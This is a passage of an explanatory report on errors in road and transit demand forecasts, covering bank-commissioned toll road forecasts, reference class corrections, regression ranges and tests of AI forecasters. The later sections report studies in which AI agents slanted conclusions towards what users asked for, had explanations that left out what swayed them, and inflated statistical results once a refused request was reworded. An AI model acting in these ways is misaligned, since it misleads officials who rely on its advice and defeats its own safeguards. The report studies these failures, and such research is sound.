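Toll roads allow a different comparison, because some forecasts are commissioned by banks that stand to lose money if traffic is too low. *Understanding and Accommodating Risk and Uncertainty in Toll Road Projects* (Lemp and Kockelman, 2009) summarises a 2002 Standard & Poor's study by Robert Bain and Michael Wilkins of 32 toll roads around the world. Bain and Wilkins rated each project's risk and compared the banks' forecasts with those commissioned by others, such as public agencies and companies bidding for the road.

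| Project risk | First-year traffic as share of forecast, commissioned by banks | First-year traffic as share of forecast, commissioned by others |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 65% |
| High | 70% | 45% |

The banks' forecasts were more accurate at every level of risk, and the difference was largest for the riskiest roads. Lemp and Kockelman find this unsurprising, because banks are more directly accountable for investors' money, while other clients may benefit from a high forecast. In an extreme example from Streetsblog's *The Great Traffic Projection Swindle* (2014), the forecasting firm Wilbur Smith stood to receive $12 million in contracts if a toll road's bonds were sold. Traffic reportedly reached a third to a half of the forecast, and the road went bankrupt in 2010.

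Incentives are a plausible explanation, but the comparison has serious limits. Dividing 32 roads into six groups leaves about five in each, and Standard & Poor's kept the details of its risk index secret. Banks may also commission forecasts later, when more is known, or for more promising roads. The selection effect of competitive bidding, which would not apply to a bank's forecast for a road whose bidder has already won, could also explain some of the difference.

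The study also found that traffic on average-risk roads rose within about five years to 95% of the banks' forecasts and 90% of the other forecasts. Later evidence casts doubt on this recovery. In Standard & Poor's 2005 update, traffic on 25 toll roads averaged 77% of forecast in the first year and 79% in the fifth. Bain compiled the agency's data while working there full-time, according to *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (Bain, 2009).

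First-year traffic was 10% to 30% below even the banks' forecasts, so having money at risk did not remove the bias. The comparison also shows only how forecasts differ by who ordered them, not how outside scrutiny affects them. Bain recommended independent peer reviews to the Australian government. Streetsblog quotes him as saying they could "reduce over-optimism, or at least detect it". The proposal is sensible, but he did not test it.

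### Publication, inspection and published errors

People who call for open models may want the model published, a capable reviewer allowed to inspect it, or its past errors published. These measures differ in their effects and in the evidence for them.

There is no before-and-after evidence that publishing a model makes its forecasts more accurate. The interviews about Summit suggest that access alone may achieve little, because consultants with full access to a model's output couldn't find its faults without a breakdown they could understand. Publishing a model would let outsiders look for errors, but someone would need the skill, time and motivation to do it.

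Inspection by a capable reviewer has the most evidence behind it. Reviewers using Summit found faults that local modellers had missed, and forecasters changed their practice as a result. But these reviewers could see detailed output, knew models from many cities and could withhold a rating. Summit's history gives little reason to expect the same results from a reviewer who can only read a final report, or whose objections a sponsor can ignore.

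Publishing forecast errors has clearly helped research. Almost everything known about the accuracy of American transit forecasts depends on it, and the agency's table of individual projects made it possible to see that the apparent improvement in accuracy largely disappears when horizon-year forecasts are used. The studies also supplied the data for STOPS. We still don't know whether publishing errors makes the next forecast more accurate, and Orlando shows how it might encourage sponsors to manipulate the forecast that will be scored.

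### Ontario's undocumented subway choices

Inspection and scoring depend on records that a government may never have made. On December 1, 2026, Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, published an audit of route and station choices for two Toronto-area subway projects, the Ontario Line and the Yonge North extension. The audit covers decisions that the province's transport ministry and its transit agency, Metrolinx, made between August 2018 and March 2022.

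Freeman (2026) reports in *Ford government relied on high-level comments like ‘better’ and ‘worse’* that some of the decisions rested on labels such as "better" and "worse". Metrolinx did not weight, rank or quantify its criteria and often relied on professional judgement. For many options, the route description included only brief comments, such as "All underground" or "impact to residential area".

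Metrolinx started with 76 possible routes for the Ontario Line and reduced them to 16. The auditor found no written reason for rejecting many of the others. Metrolinx then judged the remaining routes by a different set of criteria. It told the auditor it had been directed to begin planning and construction before completing due diligence and business cases, because the province wanted the projects to move quickly.

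An auditor can't check reasoning that nobody wrote down, even if the rejected routes were worse and experienced planners had good reasons for rejecting them. Nor can anyone compare "better" with a later passenger count, or correct one assumption to see whether the ranking changes. Researchers can at least learn from a numerical forecast that turns out to be wrong.

The project's costs show that publishing estimates alone is not enough. In 2019 Metrolinx estimated that the Ontario Line would cost C$12.6 billion, while the ministry estimated C$10.9 billion. The government announced the lower figure. By December 2026 the cost had reached C$37.7 billion (Freeman, 2026, *‘Outrageous’: Ontario line cost rises again, now $37.7 billion*). Publishing both estimates would have revealed the disagreement but not the size of the eventual error, since even the higher one was only a third of the 2026 figure.

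Spence's office had criticised Metrolinx before. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Metrolinx—GO Station Selection* (2018) concludes that the transport minister and the City of Toronto had clearly influenced the choice of two railway stations, Kirby and Lawrence East. The lack of a rigorous process had helped Metrolinx make the stations' evaluation results look better. Most of the subway decisions in the 2026 audit came after that criticism, so publishing it evidently did not ensure that Metrolinx documented its later choices.

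## Correcting a new forecast from past errors

A government can correct a new forecast from its past errors without knowing what caused them. The usual method is reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg describes in three steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class of similar completed projects, works out the distribution of their forecast errors, and places the new project in that distribution. This usually shifts the forecast towards what similar projects achieved and widens it into a range.

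If the forecast is $F$ and the percent differences in the reference class have mean $\bar{D}$ and percentiles $D_5$ and $D_{95}$, then

$$\text{central estimate} = F\left(1 + \frac{\bar{D}}{100}\right), \qquad \text{90\% range} = F\left(1 + \frac{D_5}{100}\right) \text{ to } F\left(1 + \frac{D_{95}}{100}\right)$$

Suppose planners forecast 30,000 vehicles a day for a road and use the 1,291 projects in the National Academies' database as their reference class. The average difference of −5.6% lowers the central estimate to about 28,300, and the percentiles of −37.6% and +37.0% give a range of about 18,700 to 41,100.

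Even honest forecasts need correcting, because of the selection effect. Cutting every forecast by the same percentage can rule out a project that only just looked worthwhile. But it leaves the forecasts' ranking unchanged, so it can't show which of two rival projects had a forecast raised more by chance.

According to Flyvbjerg, the method was first used in practice in 2004, to estimate the cost of a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. It relied on figures for past cost overruns that Flyvbjerg and COWI had prepared for the Department for Transport. Planners had estimated the cost at £320 million. Based on past projects, a budget of £357 million would have a 50% chance of being overrun, and a budget of £400 million would have a 20% chance. No one could determine from the statistics which risk the Scottish Parliament should accept.

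### British rules

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) requires government analysts to correct their appraisals for optimism bias by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the adjustment on their organisation's average past errors, or on those of similar public bodies. Organisations without such evidence can use generic percentages, but the *Green Book supplementary guidance* provides these only for cost and duration.

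The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) adds 46% to the estimated construction cost of a road at the first business case, 23% at the second and 20% at the last. For railways, the additions are 56%, 33% and 30%. The department has since replaced this edition, according to its *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* web page, so the current figures may differ.

The 2024 edition has no standard correction for demand. Sponsors must test how their results would change with fewer users, but they can leave the central forecast unchanged. The Department for Transport's *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026) likewise recommends optimism bias corrections for capital and operating costs. It also says ranges "should be the norm" when analysts present forecasts.

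Correcting for past errors raises a railway's early cost estimate by more than half but may not change its passenger forecast. The ministry could calculate a correction for roads from England's evaluations, in which the value of time savings was about 30% below forecast.

The Treasury's rule also assumes that forecasts always overestimate benefits. Traffic on many older toll-free roads exceeded the forecast, and lowering those forecasts would have made them less accurate.

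Flyvbjerg reports that governments and companies in several other countries, including Denmark, the Netherlands and Australia, have used reference class forecasting. This doesn't mean those governments require it. In the United States, the National Academies recommend that road forecasters report ranges.

### Predicting a range from project facts

A single range for all roads does not account for differences between them, so the National Academies used quantile regression, which predicts chosen percentiles of actual traffic. On a chart with forecasts along the bottom and counts up the side, ordinary regression fits a line through the middle of the points. Quantile regression can also fit a line with about 5% of the points below it and another with about 5% above it.

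To draw the line for percentile $\tau$ (0.95 for the 95th), the method chooses the intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \rho_\tau(A_i - \alpha - \beta F_i), \qquad \rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u & \text{if } u \geq 0 \\ (\tau - 1)u & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

For the 95th percentile, a count above the line adds 19 times as much to the sum as a count the same distance below it. This pushes the line up until only about one count in twenty lies above it.

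The simplest version uses only the forecast:

$$A_{5} = -827 + 0.624F, \qquad A_{50} = 37 + 0.941F, \qquad A_{95} = 2{,}940 + 1.421F$$

The median slope of 0.94 means the typical road carries about 6% less traffic than forecast. For a forecast of 30,000, the equations give a median of 28,300 and a range of 17,900 to 45,600. This range is wider than the one from the project percentiles because the regression treats each road segment separately, and segments vary more than project averages.

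A fuller version adds facts that planners know when they make the forecast. The table shows how much each fact moves the three lines, as a percentage of the forecast.

| Project fact | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year between forecast and opening | +0.6 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Travel model instead of a trend line or judgement | +6.8 | −0.8 | −10.1 |
| New road instead of an existing one | +9.3 | −0.8 | −9.0 |
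| Arterial road instead of a motorway | −15.0 | −6.2 | −11.6 |
| Collector or local road instead of a motorway | −21.2 | −12.6 | −32.1 |
| Each year before 2010 that the forecast was made | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

Using a travel model barely changes the median, but it narrows the range by about 17% of the forecast, or 5,100 vehicles for a forecast of 30,000. The range is also narrower for new roads, which Hoque finds counter-intuitive and suggests may be because forecasters take more care with them. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only 28 new-road projects.

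Hoque applies this version to a forecast of 30,000 for an existing arterial road, made with a travel model five years ahead, when unemployment was 4%. The range is 19,000 to 36,000, with a median of 26,000. For a trend-line forecast ten years ahead, Hoque gives a range of 21,000 to 46,000, with a median of 32,000. These figures are probably a mistake, because Hoque also says that the median is below the forecast in every example, and the published coefficients give about 17,500 to 42,200, with a median of 27,600.

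The economy in the opening year matters more than most of these facts. In a third version of the regression, also from the National Academies, which includes that year's unemployment rate, traffic falls 3% for each percentage point of unemployment. Hoque used the same figure to adjust for the recession. The forecasting version omits unemployment because planners can't know it in advance, but they can still use the third version to test a bad case. If unemployment were five points higher than expected, the median for a forecast of 30,000 vehicles would fall by about 4,500.

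Hoque also estimated equations for transit ridership, using the 164 US projects. For a forecast of 30,000 passengers a day, the equations give a median ridership of 16,800 and a range of 8,700 to 31,300. They don't work for small lines, because the lower end of the range is negative for forecasts below about 4,100 passengers a day.

According to the National Academies, one advantage of ranges is that people will consider a forecast accurate if the count falls within its range. That test seems too generous for a 90% range, which is drawn so that about nine in ten of the past forecasts would pass. The range is more useful for checking a decision before construction than for judging the forecaster afterwards.

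### Whether the number of lanes changes

A wide range matters only if some traffic levels within it would change the decision. The procedure in *NCHRP Report 765*, an American forecasting manual, builds on this idea. According to *Half-lane rule and extensions in project-level traffic forecasting*, the analyst first identifies which forecast figures are critical to a design or to the decision to build, then estimates or assumes how the errors in those figures are distributed.

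Suppose the road with a forecast of 30,000 is a rural one, and each pair of opposing lanes can carry 22,000 vehicles a day, as in the half-lane test. The road would need two lanes each way at the forecast volume or at the top of the range, 41,100, but only one at the bottom, 18,700. The decision therefore changes if traffic is at least 27% below forecast.

In the simplest regression, the 5th percentile of traffic is 17,900 and the 20th is 23,800. Interpolating between them gives a roughly 15% chance that traffic will be below 22,000, which would make the second pair of lanes unnecessary.

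The answer also depends on how freely planners want traffic to flow. If they allow a quarter less traffic per lane, one lane each way carries 16,500 vehicles and two lanes each way carry 33,000. One lane each way is then too few for any traffic level in the range, and there is about a 20% chance that the road will need three lanes each way. On an urban motorway, two lanes each way can carry about 81,600 vehicles at full capacity, so no traffic level in the range would require a third.

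These calculations cover only the opening year. Engineers usually design a road for its horizon year, and the regression includes no data on the errors of forecasts that far ahead. The real chance of building the wrong number of lanes could be considerably higher.

The Treasury requires a similar check on value for money. Analysts have to calculate switching values, the points at which a changed assumption would make the preferred option no longer worth choosing. If a road stops being worthwhile below 25,000 vehicles a day, officials need to know how often traffic on similar roads has fallen that far short of its forecast. The Treasury also suggests valuing flexibility, which for a road could mean building one pair of lanes and reserving land for another.

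### Tests on other projects

The regression's ranges fit the National Academies' own projects by design, so they have to be tested on other projects to see how well they work elsewhere. The 39 Virginia projects that the team left out of the database provide a rough test. Traffic on those projects was typically about 24% below forecast. Lowering the forecasts by 6% would have reduced the shortfall only to about 19%.

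The database also allows a test of corrections over time. In the table below, each group of projects gets a correction equal to the average error of the group before it.

| Projects opened | Correction to forecasts (%) | Mean difference before correction (%) | Mean difference after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 | +8.4 | +26.3 | +16.5 |
| 2003–2007 | +26.3 | −2.3 | −22.6 |
| 2008–2014 | −2.3 | −8.2 | −6.0 |
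| After 2014 | −8.2 | −13.4 | −5.7 |

The correction helped three times out of four, but the one failure, when growth in driving levelled off, added about as much error as the three successes removed. The test is crude because the groups contain different kinds of projects, and forecasters would not have had all the earlier counts in time. Still, it suggests that planners should be more cautious about shifting a road forecast than about widening its range.

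Tests of reference class forecasting on costs are more encouraging, although they don't show that it would improve traffic forecasts. According to the Department for Transport, Bayram and a co-author (2016) found that the method improved cost forecasts for 420 building projects in Turkey and was the most accurate method at early stages. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that it outperformed two other methods on 56 projects. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects (2020) also found it more accurate than conventional cost estimation, but the consultancy had calculated the Department's percentages, so it was partly judging its own work.

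### Old errors and reformed practice

An agency that has improved its forecasting can object that its old errors no longer apply. Evidence from American transit gives this objection some support. According to Hoque, ridership on projects in the main federal grant programme was on average 43.4% below forecasts made before 2001 and 17.4% below later ones. If planners had cut the later forecasts by 43.4%, ridership would have exceeded the corrected forecasts by 46% on average.

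Those forecasts were still too high, so leaving them uncorrected would also have been wrong. A correction based on recent projects would be better, but there are fewer of them, and a line planned today may not have a passenger count for ten years. The road regression partly deals with this by giving older forecasts a wider range, but it can't account for a reform whose first projects have not yet opened.

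A reformed agency could reasonably ask for a smaller correction if it can show what it changed and has at least some results, because reform without results is only a reason to expect improvement.

### Which projects are similar

Flyvbjerg advises choosing a class broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. Analysts following this advice could still disagree considerably about which class to use. The next table applies different classes from the same database to the forecast of 30,000 vehicles. The breakdown by traffic volume comes from the National Academies.

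| Reference class | Projects | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 1,291 | 18,700–41,100 |
| Forecasts of 22,001–30,000 | 133 | 17,900–42,500 |
| Forecasts of 30,001–40,000 | 115 | 18,100–33,700 |
| Added capacity on existing roads | 281 | 19,500–45,600 |
| New roads | 28 | 24,300–31,200 |

Adding one vehicle to the forecast moves it into the next volume class and lowers the top of the range by almost 9,000. For the rural road, a sponsor who wanted two lanes each way could choose the class of new roads, whose range does not go below 22,000. But that class has only 28 projects, so each end of its range depends on just one or two roads.

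One remedy is for the funding ministry to define the classes before sponsors submit their forecasts. The British ministry publishes standard categories for costs, asks for evidence if a sponsor wants a different percentage, and makes the final decision. Regression also helps because it combines several facts about a project without sorting roads into classes, although someone still has to choose the facts.

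The National Academies prefer local data where an agency has enough, so that an agency with a good record can report a narrower range. But an agency could also get a narrower range by keeping only its accurate forecasts, so the local record needs to include every forecast from the start.

### Sponsors who expect the cut

Sponsors can inflate their forecasts to offset a correction they know is coming. Suppose a ministry cuts every rail forecast by 25%, and a line qualifies for a grant if its corrected forecast is at least 9,000 passengers a day. Two sponsors each expect exactly 9,000. The honest one submits that number and misses out when the ministry cuts it to 6,750, while the other qualifies by submitting 12,000, which the ministry cuts to 9,000.

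When the winning line opens, it carries 9,000 passengers, 25% below the submitted forecast. The ministry's records now appear to confirm that it should cut forecasts by 25%. The records don't include the honest forecast, because the line it was for was never built.

Flyvbjerg accepts that a better method is not enough when sponsors benefit from high numbers, and calls for more transparency and accountability. A ministry could base the correction on each forecaster's own record, so that exaggerating once would lead to a larger cut next time. This could work for consulting firms that produce many forecasts, but would hardly work for a city that builds one line in a generation. In that case, the ministry could commission its own forecast from someone who doesn't benefit if the line goes ahead, and correct that forecast instead.

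## Controlled tests of AI systems that forecast or advise

A ministry that wants a disinterested forecaster might consider an AI system, which earns no fee when a railway goes ahead. Researchers have tested whether such systems forecast accurately and whether their conclusions shift towards what the person asking wants. Most of the tests use large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer written requests. The best models now predict public events about as well as the best human forecasters, but hardly anyone has tested them on travel demand.

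### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Testing a model on past events is risky because the outcome may be in its training text or turn up in a web search. A model asked today to forecast ridership on Phoenix's light rail could simply repeat the published count. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such tests, describes a test on past questions where leaked information affected 1.65% of search results. Researchers therefore prefer questions about the future and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

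In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. All the answers were due to be known by May. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

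*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six tournaments. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
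| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. These results are for a selected team, and the selection mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In the spring, none of Metaculus's own bots, which mostly gave a commercial model a standard prompt and a news summary, reached the top ten. An official who types a question into a chatbot may therefore get a worse forecast than the winning bots would give, although Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

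### Scoring a probability

The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each. If eight of them happen, the score is $(8 \times 0.04 + 2 \times 0.64)/10 = 0.16$. If only five happen, it is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

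*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a low score is not always impressive. If only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It uses Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. In October 2025, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, earlier than projected, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it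 could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with current systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the old baseline as a caveat. The Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem because people and bots answered the same questions in the same months. Those tournaments also found almost no difference between the two groups.

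Another objection is that the AI systems see the current market price on half of ForecastBench's questions, which come from prediction markets and similar platforms. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that 442 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none reliably beat it. The superforecasters didn't reliably beat it either. An AI system may therefore be able to match the superforecasters on these questions by doing little more than staying close to the price, but it would have no market price to use when forecasting ridership on a proposed tram line.

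Matching the best human forecasters also doesn't make an AI accurate when everyone makes the same mistake. Alexander notes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, within the year. AI has since solved one. Danish road forecasters made a similar shared mistake when they expected the fall in traffic after the oil crises to last.

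### Whether 90% means nine in ten

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven language model versions on football matches and found that their probabilities for wins, draws and losses were fairly well calibrated. The models also rated their confidence in each forecast. Their favoured result was correct for 73% of the matches in the most confident group and 50% in the least confident.

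AI systems do worse when forecasting less familiar subjects. All six models tested in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) were overconfident when they forecast whether or when a scientific result would occur. On multiple-choice questions, two of the newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were fairly well calibrated.

The largest gap between forecast and result comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), in which a model chose 87 unproved conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of resolving each. The estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351. Estimating 10% every time would have earned a better score of 0.093, but nobody knew the success rate in advance. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, because the model did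 better on those it rated as easier.

Overconfidence also appears when the answer is already in the documents. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), when OpenAI's model reported confidence of 90% or more, its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated unless the evidence was buried among other material. An official therefore can't tell from a system's stated confidence how often it will be right without knowing its record on similar questions. Such a record is harder to build for a city's first tram, which has no local precedent, than for football, which has thousands of recorded matches.

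### Few tests of what planners ask

A ridership forecast is conditional, because it predicts how many people would use a line if the government built it. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

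Even a good conditional forecast may not isolate the effect of a decision. Cities tend to build lines where travel is already growing, so a forecast might correctly predict more travel in corridors that get a line, even if the line doesn't cause the increase. The institute is studying this problem with the strategy game Freeciv. Unlike a planning ministry working on a real city, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

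Few published tests cover travel itself, and those mostly concern individual choices. *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling* (2026) tested how well nine models predicted which of five options survey respondents would choose. The best model was right about 70% of the time, and including details of people's usual travel improved the predictions substantially. *TransMode-LLM* (2026) also predicts individuals' choices, and notes that systematic research on adapting language models to this task was still missing.

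A model that predicts individual commuters' choices with 70% accuracy may still forecast total ridership badly. Suppose 70 out of 100 commuters drive and 30 take the bus. A model that predicts "car" for everyone is right 70% of the time but forecasts no bus passengers. Another model could also make 30 mistakes but forecast the correct number of bus passengers, if it predicted "bus" for 15 of the drivers and "car" for 15 of the bus passengers.

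Language models might also replace some of the travel diaries that planners collect from residents. In *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3, an older model, wrote diaries for Connecticut that were about as realistic as those from the classical methods tested, or more so. The study warns that the model may represent some groups and places better than others, which could make planners over- or underestimate demand. It did not use the diaries for actual planning.

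None of these studies compares a forecast for a new road or railway with a later count. The closest substitutes are numerical questions about things like economic statistics. The Metaculus bots did slightly better than the professionals on such questions in spring 2026, but there were only 21 questions, and the answers came within months. Opening-year forecasts for transit lines typically look five to ten years ahead, and nobody can yet know how accurate 2026 systems are over that period.

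Forecasting tests also score every question, so they don't measure the selection effect that would arise if officials built only the transit lines with the highest AI forecasts.

### The same evidence with a different request

Many human forecasters feel pressure to please clients, and language models may learn a similar tendency because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research found that agreeing with the user was among the best predictors of a good rating. Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy. In more recent experiments that the paper summarises, a user's stated opinion reliably swayed models, but claiming to be an expert had little effect. In another test, 11 models sided with the user in 48% of moral conflicts, whichever side the user took.

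Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested AI on a task closer to policy advice than personal disputes are. They asked two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents had the same survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. The agents chose their statistical methods, ran the analysis and wrote a conclusion 20 times for each version of the request.

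| Request | Claude Code found support for the hypothesis | Codex found support for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Agent told that it believes the hypothesis and favours tougher immigration laws | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Agent told to select the results closest to the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The assigned belief had no detectable effect on the agents' average estimates, whereas human teams opposed to immigration had found slightly more negative effects than other teams. But with only 20 runs, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate shift. An increase from 2 to 5 favourable conclusions could be random, or the belief could have more than doubled the probability of one. The agents were also given the belief as part of their role, which differs from a client mentioning what they hope to hear.

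The explicit instruction changed Claude Code's conclusions without changing its statistics much. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%. In the neutral version, about half the runs set a rule in advance for what would count as support, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the instruction, 12 of the 20 runs set no such rule, and at least ten of those found support. An auditor who checked only the calculations would have missed nearly all of the change in conclusions.

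In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model a finished summary of statistical results, so it had no choice of method. They paired the summary with one of four instructions and ran each combination 30 times. The table shows how often the model drew the wrong conclusion.

| What the data showed | Neutral (%) | Asked for honesty (%) | Told to look for support (%) | Told to look for faults (%) |
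|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0 | 0 | 3 | 97 |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearly no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Too little data to tell | 3 | 13 | 100 | 70 |

Most of the responses behind the 100% figure rejected the effect that the user wanted, so the figure does not reflect flattery. But they did so with too much certainty, since the data could not rule the effect out. The 97% is more worrying for policy advice, because an official who dislikes a project could ask for harsh criticism and get a report that dismisses sound evidence.

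The instructions changed the model's tone more easily than its conclusions. When the data clearly showed no effect and the model was told to look for support, it kept the right conclusion every time, but 90% of its responses were worded more positively or negatively than a neutral summary would be. Only five of all 480 responses presented a result more favourably than the data justified. Another AI model scored the responses, and each row of the table relies on a single data summary, so the percentages might be quite different with other data. The instructions were also much blunter than most clients' would be.

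Rewording a request can get AI agents to do what they refused to do when asked directly. Balani and Panda describe a 2026 experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two AI agents refused direct requests for statistically significant results, treating them as scientific misconduct. When the researchers described the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many versions of the analysis and produced inflated results.

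Agents also seem to favour significant results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) studied how coding agents chose between ways of measuring employment and setting up a comparison. The agents picked a given option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it produced the most significant result. They also appeared to consider whether an option was sensible, and their behaviour varied by model and context. The effect is similar to that of human forecasters rechecking only disappointing numbers.

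No grant or contract depended on the answers in these experiments. In the Metaculus tournament, bot makers competed for $50,000 in prizes for accuracy, while some travel-forecasting consultants had reason to produce a high number. Real clients can also reject a draft and ask again. In a 2023 experiment, challenging an answer with "Are you sure?" made all ten models less accurate, but those models are now obsolete. Recent models also often identify a task as a possible test, so they may behave differently in real work.

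### Forecasts with visible steps

AI forecasting agents usually collect evidence, discuss it in a few paragraphs and then state a probability, without showing how they derived the probability from the evidence. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, developed a procedure called AuditForecast that makes an agent record these steps. The agent first chooses a quantitative model, such as a standard formula for how share prices move, and uses it to calculate a base probability. It records the model, the data sources and the main assumptions.

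The agent then looks for factors that the model leaves out, such as a sudden political event. For each one it records the evidence, explains why the base probability doesn't already include it, and assigns a multiplier. The final calculation uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen:

$$o = o_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n} LR_i, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

If the base probability is 40%, the odds $o_0$ are 0.67. Multiplying them by 1.5 for a favourable factor and by 0.8 for an unfavourable one raises the odds to 0.8, which gives a final probability $p$ of 44%.

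Cao and colleagues tested the procedure on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, including contracts on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The table gives Brier scores.

| Model and market | Ordinary search agent | With AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
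| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |

The structured forecasts were better in every row, by 8% to 24%. They also beat the market price in four of the six rows, which no forecaster on ForecastBench has reliably done. Many of the Polymarket questions asked whether a share price would end up in a certain range, and the base formula alone did better than the market on those. On Polymarket's sports questions, all the methods scored about 0.25, roughly what a forecaster gets by always answering 50%.

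It is less clear which part of the procedure helps. In a smaller test on 37 events, the full version scored 0.076, and a version in which the agent combined the same kind of factors in prose scored 0.082. With so few events, that difference could easily be chance. On a set of 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and adding the factors improved this only to 0.094. Much of the gain there probably comes from choosing a suitable quantitative model.

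The records also let Cao and colleagues examine the forecasts once the outcomes were known. For the share-price questions, the agent used the same type of formula 92% of the time but took the formula's key input, a measure of how much the price fluctuates, from different sources. It judged the direction of 73% of the factors correctly and the size of 66%, and overstated factors more often than it understated them. News of an Iran ceasefire drove much of a market rally, but only about half the forecasts included it as a factor, even though the agent had often found the news. Another AI model made these judgements with hindsight, so the percentages are approximate. Nobody could have attempted this analysis with a forecast that consisted of a few paragraphs and a number.

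The multipliers are still the agent's own estimates, and small errors in them compound. If the base probability is 50% and three irrelevant factors each multiply the odds by 1.2 instead of 1, the final probability is 63%. Lave's "compound optimism" works the same way. The agent's written reasons might not reveal what skewed the estimates. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises another experiment from 2023, in which a suggested answer in the prompt shifted models' conclusions but their explanations didn't mention it. Cao and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't test whether the multipliers change when the agent is told which answer its client would prefer.

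## Records and audits of AI systems in government use

AuditForecast's records come from an experiment. Many governments already use AI advice daily, but there is hardly any public evidence of how often it is right. One of the few independent audits of a working system examined its fairness rather than its accuracy. The main legal duties to monitor AI do not cover most forecasts.

### What the systems do

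*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government AI into five types. Hand-coded systems apply rules written by people, for example to calculate benefits. Glass-box and black-box systems learn from data, and differ in whether people can follow how they reach a result. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, can handle many tasks, and agentic systems can also carry out steps on their own.

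The first two systems in the table come from *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency.

| System | What it produces | Who acts on it |
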